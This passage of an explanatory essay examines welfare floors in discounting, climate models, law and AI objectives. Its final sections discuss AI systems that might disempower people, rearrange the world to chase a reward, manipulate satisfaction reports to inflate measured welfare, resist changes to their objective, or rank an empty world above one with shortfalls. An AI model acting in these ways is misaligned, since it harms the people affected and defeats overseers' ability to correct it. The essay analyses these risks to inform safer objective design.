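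If welfare is the logarithm of the amount by which consumption exceeds 10, η is 1.2 for a society at 60 and 6 for a society at 12. With ρ at 0 and growth of 1.5 percent, the discount rate is 1.8 percent for the first society and 9 percent for the second. If consumption in the second society is instead falling by 0.5 percent a year, its discount rate is −3 percent. When people today are close to the threshold, the threshold can therefore greatly strengthen the case for cutting emissions now if future people will be poorer, or greatly weaken it if they will be richer.

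A single discount rate for all consumption can hide a shortage of something essential. Kyllönen and Basso see promise in using a separate rate for each resource. If people in 2150 will have more electronics but less fresh water, we could then discount future electronics while giving future water more weight than water today.

#### Extinction discounting

Chichilnisky and colleagues defend one reason to discount welfare itself, that future people may never exist. Extinction discounting weights each generation by the probability that humanity survives until then. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, people living 100 years from now get about 90 percent of full weight and people living 1,000 years from now get about 37 percent. Everyone who does exist counts equally, so a larger generation gets more total weight. If population grows faster than the risk of extinction reduces the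 weights, total weight rises from one generation to the next for a while.

The method gives a finite total if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and welfare has upper and lower limits. This answers the argument that endless streams of welfare logically have to be discounted. Kenneth Arrow also argued for discounting on the grounds that equal concern for all later generations could require excessive sacrifices from the present one. Extinction discounting does little to reduce those sacrifices when the risk is only 0.1 percent a year. A floor limits them directly by forbidding any saving that would take the present generation below it.

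However, discounting for extinction risk doesn't keep distant generations above a floor. In the model of capital and an exhaustible resource, a constant risk of extinction affects the plan in the same way as any other discount rate, so consumption still approaches zero if humanity survives for a very long time. The possibility of early extinction is a poor reason to leave later generations with almost nothing if they do exist, and a floor would prevent that.

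### A climate model with a poverty line

*Sufficientarianism and the economics of climate change* (2025) criticises climate economists for using ethical assumptions that leave out important considerations of justice, most clearly whether people have enough. One exception is JUSTICE, a model of the economy and the climate that Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel (2026) describe in *Normative Uncertainty Dominates Near-Term Mitigation Policy Decisions in Integrated Assessment Models*. Researchers can use it to compare emission cuts under different theories of justice.

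The JUSTICE model divides the world into 57 regions and uses 1,001 possible climate responses to emissions. Its sufficiency version sets a threshold of $1.25 a day in 2005 prices, which was then the World Bank's poverty line. The model subtracts this amount from each region's average consumption before calculating welfare, so welfare falls without limit as average consumption approaches the threshold.

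Of the four theories tested, the one with this threshold led to the most warming by the end of the century. Its recommended policy allowed poor regions to grow and cut emissions more slowly at first, but from about 2050 it cut them more deeply than the utilitarian policy did. Warming stayed below 2°C under the theory that gave extra weight to poorer regions without a threshold, and under a version that also penalised inequality between regions.

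This is a useful warning that a floor doesn't automatically favour strong climate policy. When the people closest to the line are alive now, the cost of cutting emissions can push them towards it. But three features of the test limit what it can tell us about floors in general:

- The sufficiency and utilitarian versions discounted future welfare, which reduces the value of preventing distant damage. Some of the extra warming may therefore come from discounting instead of the threshold.
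- The model uses each region's average consumption, so a region can pass while millions of its people are below the line.
- It also averages over the 1,001 climate responses before applying the line. A region with $3 a day in half of them and $0.50 in the other half has an average of $1.75 and passes.

In a broader analysis of the model, Biswas and colleagues find that ethical choices explain more than half of the variation in recommended emission cuts for 2050, while uncertainty about how the climate will respond has the least influence. The choice between a floor and another rule can therefore matter more than better climate forecasts for decisions over the next few decades.

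Researchers can also apply a theory of justice after modellers have produced their results. Scheifinger, Brutschin and colleagues, in *Exploring patterns of distributional justice in global climate change mitigation scenarios*, turn such theories into numerical requirements and check whether the scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change collected for its sixth assessment meet them. To apply a floor, researchers could check whether every region has enough energy for basic needs. This can identify scenarios that fail, but it doesn't show which of the passing scenarios is best.

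### Minimums in law and official policy

Official texts often mention the needs or interests of future people but rarely set a minimum level of welfare. The best known is the 1987 report of the Brundtland Commission, which the United Nations set up to study environment and development. The report defines sustainable development as development that meets present needs without compromising "the ability of future generations to meet their own needs" (quoted in Long and Martinet).

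This is close to a floor, because basic needs are an absolute standard. The report also gives overriding priority to the essential needs of the world's poor, which resembles giving absolute priority to people below a threshold. But it doesn't say how much food, energy or health care is enough, and it protects people's ability to meet their needs, whether or not they use that ability.

In March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that a climate law was partly unconstitutional. The law set annual emission limits only up to 2030, and the court found that it allowed such high emissions before then that people might later have to accept drastic restrictions on their freedom. The ruling requires parliament to spread the burden more fairly over time, which involves comparing periods and doesn't set a floor.

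The judges also considered whether the constitution guarantees an ecological minimum standard of living, which would be a floor, and found that even if it did, Germany had not violated it. They held that the state's duty to protect life and health extends to future generations, but that people who don't exist yet have no individual rights to enforce. The complainants who won were already alive, and the judges ruled for them to protect the freedom they would need later in life.

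The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. In it, governments promise to safeguard the needs and interests of people who don't exist yet and to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The declaration is not legally binding and sets no minimum level of welfare for future generations.

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice found that states have a general legal duty to take proper care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that they should consider the interests of future generations when deciding how to meet their obligations. The opinion recognises 1.5°C as the main limit on warming that countries have agreed to pursue, but this limit does not set a minimum level of welfare. At 1.5°C, a rich city with sea walls and air conditioning may be well above any reasonable floor, while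 a farming village without irrigation may be below it.

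## Floors in the objectives of AI systems

The designer of an AI system's objective can't leave the standard as vague as these official texts do. If the system ranks outcomes by a numerical score, the formula determines how much each person's welfare level counts, even if the designer never thought about it. Most research on such formulas concerns small tasks, but a few authors have asked what a powerful system should aim at in the long run.

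### An argument against any fixed welfare function

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that a system making high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as an autonomous weapon or software that allocates doctors' time, should not have an objective that ranks every possible outcome. The argument relies on a theorem, published by Gustaf Arrhenius in 2000, that every complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six unattractive conclusions. These include the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion, and extreme priority, which is the claim that no number of new people with excellent lives can make up for one person's fall from a life barely worth living to one slightly below neutral.

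This theorem also applies to a floor. With absolute priority below a threshold of 10, one person's fall from 1 to −1 raises the total shortfall from 9 to 11, and adding a billion people at 50 doesn't reduce it. A defender of absolute priority can reply that extreme priority is the right conclusion to accept. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of the six into a system while people disagree so much about them.

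Combining several goals doesn't help much either. Suppose ten billion people live at welfare level 50, and the objective adds total welfare to average welfare, with the average weighted so that each term equals 500 billion. If new technology makes room for a trillion people at level 5, the total rises to 5,000 billion while the weighted average falls to 50 billion, so the larger population ranks far higher. Learning the objective from human feedback has the same problem if the result is a complete ranking, because the people giving the feedback share the conflicting intuitions behind the theorem.

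Eckersley proposes making the objective explicitly uncertain. Timmer's chain of trade-offs is a simple test case for this. It contains three attractive claims that can't all be true: Y is better than X, Z is better than Y, and X is better than Z.

One option is to leave some pairs unranked, but leaving a single pair unranked isn't enough. If Y is better than X and Z is better than Y, then Z is better than X, so X and Z can't be unranked. At least two of the three claims have to become uncertain, and Eckersley proves that the same holds for any impossibility theorem whose claims form a cycle.

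Another option is to assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the three claims, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and at least one claim has a probability of 1/3 or more of being violated. With n claims, that minimum is 1/n, so at least one of the six conclusions in Arrhenius's theorem has a probability of at least 1/6.

A system with an uncertain objective could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads by a large enough margin, and otherwise ask people to decide. Eckersley also mentions doing nothing, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better option, and admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing can leave people below any reasonable floor, for example if a city's water supply is failing.

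Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with open-ended objectives they are certain of will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. Neither conjecture has been proved. An agent that is unsure what is best has a reason to tolerate other people's influence, but it may also have a reason to take their money, energy and computing power, because these are useful for almost any objective.

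More recent arguments against fixed objectives don't depend on population ethics. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that human preferences are too complex to write down, so a system has to optimise an approximation. In their example, a robot with an untrained controller falls over, but a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward might rearrange the whole world to get more of it. They prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough system with a fixed objective based on outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Their solution is to limit the system's capabilities. A welfare function with a floor is still a fixed objective based on outcomes, so adding a floor isn't enough to avoid their result.

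### Zero utility and the risk of extinction

If a technology could cause extinction, deciding whether to develop it requires comparing extinction with life at various welfare levels. The result can depend heavily on which welfare level we count as zero.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk a planner acting for humanity would accept in exchange for the faster growth that advanced AI could bring. Their utility function is

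u(C) = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here C is consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, as in the earlier formula for discounting. A person at subsistence and a person who has died both have a utility of 0.

A simplified illustration, not their own calculation, shows why this matters. If η is 2, the formula becomes u = 1 − 1/C, so utility approaches 1 as consumption rises but never reaches it. Suppose AI will either make consumption grow without limit, giving a utility of practically 1, or cause extinction immediately. Without AI, consumption stays at its present level for the same length of time.

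- If present consumption is 10 times subsistence, its utility is 0.9, and the planner accepts an extinction risk of at most 10 percent.
- If present consumption is twice subsistence, its utility is 0.5, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50 percent.

We can turn the first case into the second without changing anyone's life, by deciding that subsistence requires five times as much. Raising our estimate of what people need makes this planner more willing to risk their extinction, because their present lives then count as closer to not existing. A floor is supposed to do the opposite, so a designer who wants a generous floor should keep it separate from the level that counts as equal to death.

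In Growiec and Prettner's calculations, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year if people stay in control and by 30 percent if AI takes over, and the planner discounts future utility at 3 percent. With η at 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. With η at 2, the maximum is about 0.001 percent. With η at 1, where utility can grow without bound, the maximum is 45 percent.

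The limits for η above 1 are so low partly because of the zero point, the level of consumption at which utility is zero. The published results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that level. If the zero point were $1.25 a day, the poverty line in the JUSTICE climate model, present consumption would be about $21 million per person a year. The table uses the published formulas and growth rates but also includes results for higher zero points.

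| Present consumption, as a multiple of the zero point | Highest acceptable risk, η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,000 (implied by the published results) | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 77% | 20% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 88% | 49% | 28% |

Growiec and Prettner report that some leaders of AI companies have put the probability of catastrophe at about 10 to 25 percent. The planner would refuse to go ahead on any of these estimates if the limit were 0.28 percent, but with a limit of 20 percent, the decision would depend on which estimate is right.

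Their conclusion that society should spend far more on AI safety is less sensitive to the zero point. They find that, with η at 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. The same formula still gives about 71 percent if present consumption is only 10 times the zero point.

### Welfare levels in reinforcement learning

Some AI researchers use welfare functions as objectives, mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical reward. Their formulas closely resemble the ones that economists apply to generations. But the parties whose rewards count are users of a service, programs in a game or, in one experiment, crops, and a party's total reward measures success at a task rather than how well a life goes.

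The standard objective in reinforcement learning is the expected sum of rewards, usually with discounting. If a task always lasts the same number of steps, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. If the program can affect when the task ends, the constant matters, just as the zero point of welfare matters when population size can vary. For example, ten steps worth 3 each are better than twenty steps worth 1 each, by 30 to 20. If we add 2 to every reward, the twenty steps are better, by 60 to 50. Long-run average reward, another common objective, ignores any finite run of terrible steps.

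#### Fair objectives for several parties

If a task affects several parties, each has its own total reward, or return, and a welfare function combines the returns into one score. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) requires that improving returns never lower this score and that swapping the parties never change it. These conditions are close to Pareto and anonymity. The paper also requires the function to favor equality.

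Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train groups of programs with the same family of curves that Atkinson used for incomes. Their α corresponds to Atkinson's ε, so a higher α gives more priority to the worst-off program. The curves require positive numbers, so Xu and colleagues assume positive rewards and also add a positive constant to every return. They add it for technical reasons, but it affects how much priority the worst off get, as adding 100 to everyone's welfare did for policies A and B. They found that training became unstable when α was above 1, because the objective then depended heavily on whichever programs were learning worst.

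A rank-weighted objective gives more weight to lower returns, much as discounting by rank gives more weight to worse-off generations. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this objective as a popular measure of fairness, along with the lowest return and the product of all returns. None of these measures gives special importance to any level above zero.

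#### An experiment with four crops

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, tested rank weighting in a simulated farm. A program moves around a 10-by-10 grid and harvests apples, melons, berries and wheat, which differ in value and in how fast they grow back. Each crop counts as one party, and its return is the reward the program earns from it. They trained three standard learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN) to maximise the plain sum, and versions of all three to maximise a rank-weighted sum. They repeated the experiment with five random starting points.

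| Algorithm and objective | Total reward | Lowest crop | Highest crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, plain sum | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| PPO, rank-weighted | 483 | 52 | 203 |
| A2C, plain sum | 600 | 0.01 | 600 |
| A2C, rank-weighted | 614 | 0.00 | 613 |
| DQN, plain sum | 530 | 0.09 | 506 |
| DQN, rank-weighted | 619 | 0.05 | 559 |

When PPO maximised the sum, it harvested almost nothing but a single crop. Rank weighting raised the lowest return to an average of 52 but reduced the total by 31 percent, and the lowest return varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 28. With A2C and DQN, rank weighting didn't raise the lowest return. So an objective that favours the worst off doesn't guarantee that a program will learn to help them.

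Siddique and colleagues also tried adjusting the actions of programs that had already learned to maximise the sum. This raised PPO's total to 804, but the lowest-earning crop still earned only 0.03. The method worked much better in a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, where it produced the highest minimum populations of any method tested.

They also prove what they call a welfare floor, but it protects only the combined score. If the smallest weight is 0.1, a program that earns 700 in total has a rank-weighted score of at least 70, even if all 700 comes from one crop.

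#### Guaranteeing a minimum

To protect every party, a designer can maximise the total subject to a minimum return m:

maximise J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ, with Jᵢ ≥ m for every party i

In the farm experiment, a minimum of 50 would exclude every program in the table except PPO with rank weighting. But J usually stands for an expected return, so the minimum guarantees only what each party can expect on average. A party could still end up with nothing, as in the earlier coin toss.

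Some constraints that look like welfare floors actually protect equality. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) sets a minimum for an index of how evenly programs share the work. The index is 1 if two programs complete one task each, and 0.9 if one completes 100 tasks and the other 50. A minimum of 0.95 would permit the first outcome and forbid the second, although both programs complete far more tasks in the second.

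*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) comes closer to an absolute floor. Its method keeps a language model's score for a quality such as harmlessness above a fixed threshold, for instance −12, instead of maximizing it. The threshold applies to responses, not to people. According to the paper, choosing it is fairly easy in practice, because another model can judge which responses are harmless and human feedback can refine the choice. Nobody can set a floor for future generations this way, because there is no sample of their lives to inspect.

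It can be hard to decide how much priority the worst off should get, even in a well-defined task. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, offer decision-makers a small set of policies, because a small change in the welfare function can lead to a very different policy. They studied a health programme with a limited budget for contacting patients, using a family of welfare functions that ranges from the average return to the lowest return. They found three policies such that, for each function, at least one achieves 60 percent or more of the best possible score. The family contains no fixed floors, since doubling every return never changes its rankings. But a designer could use the same approach for floors, by showing people the best policy for a floor of 8, 10 or 12 before they choose.

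### Should a long-run objective include a floor?

A floor matters most in a system powerful enough to achieve its objective. Such a system would choose B over A if it maximised total welfare, and a large enough gain for the first generation could outweigh any loss to the third. Growiec and Prettner warn that a system maximising total welfare could bring about the repugnant conclusion, while one maximising average welfare might restrict births or even kill people. A floor would count against pushing existing people into deprivation, and against killing them if an early death would leave their lifetime welfare below the floor.

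People may also find it easier to agree on a floor than on a complete welfare function. For example, they can agree that nobody should starve without agreeing on how to divide great wealth. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that people can debate at length what it would mean to align AI with all of humanity, but largely agree that an unsurvivable world would be bad. There may be many other outcomes that nearly everyone considers worse than the status quo.

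In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) go further and propose replacing optimisation with satisficing, which means aiming for an outcome that is good enough. A floor with absolute priority still requires optimisation, because the system must remove every shortfall it can, however small, and then maximise welfare above the threshold.

Even a limited goal can lead to extreme behaviour. Eckersley cites an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a system with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips keeps checking whether it has miscounted. Similarly, a system that gives absolute priority to a floor might use all its spare resources to make a one-in-a-billion breach slightly less likely. Eckersley suggests rounding the probabilities or attaching a small penalty to further actions. Both changes seem sensible, but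 with either one the floor no longer has absolute priority when the risk of a breach is very small.

A more serious danger is that giving the floor absolute priority can rank a future with no more births above one in which almost everyone lives very well but a few people fall below the floor, because a world without people has no shortfalls. Philosophers treat this as an objection to the ranking, but a powerful AI system might act on the ranking. The designer would have to apply the floor only to people who will exist whatever the system does, or rule out extinction separately.

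Setting the threshold too low or too high could also do lasting damage. In the model with an exhaustible resource, a planner who had to provide at least 10 units of consumption gave later generations exactly 10 forever. If people need 12, almost everyone who ever lives would have too little, even though the society could have sustained 12. A threshold of 13 would be impossible to meet, and every generation's small shortfall would take priority over everything else that people value.

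The system also has to rely on some measure of welfare. Growiec and Prettner describe an objective that includes some of the goods people consume but leaves out others they need to survive, such as fresh water or oxygen. Providing the missing goods uses resources and adds nothing to measured welfare, so the system provides as little of them as it can. A floor under the measured goods wouldn't protect the missing ones, because each necessity needs its own minimum and someone has to identify it in advance.

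Absolute priority for people below the floor makes a bad measure of welfare more dangerous. If the threshold is 10, raising someone's measured welfare from 9.9 to 10 outweighs any real gain above it. If changing how people report their satisfaction is easier than improving their lives, a capable system has a strong reason to change the reports. One advantage of a floor is that it creates no further reason to inflate the measure once everyone is above the threshold, whereas an objective that maximises the sum always does.

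Finally, a designer might fix the standard too early. Growiec and Prettner point out that people's understanding of human needs has changed repeatedly, and that a system will tend to resist changes to its objective because any change would interfere with achieving the current one. This is less of a risk for a low floor than for a complete welfare function, since starvation and untreated illness will probably remain bad for people. But if the designer set the floor too low, later generations might be unable to raise it.

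Most of these dangers are greatest when the system acts on its own to minimise shortfalls. A designer could instead use a range of plausible floors to decide when the system must ask permission. The system could go ahead with a plan that clearly keeps every generation above the whole range, and would otherwise ask people to decide, as Eckersley suggests for uncertain objectives. These people will sometimes make mistakes, and in an emergency there may be no time to ask them. But they could still move the floor as they learn more about what a good life requires.
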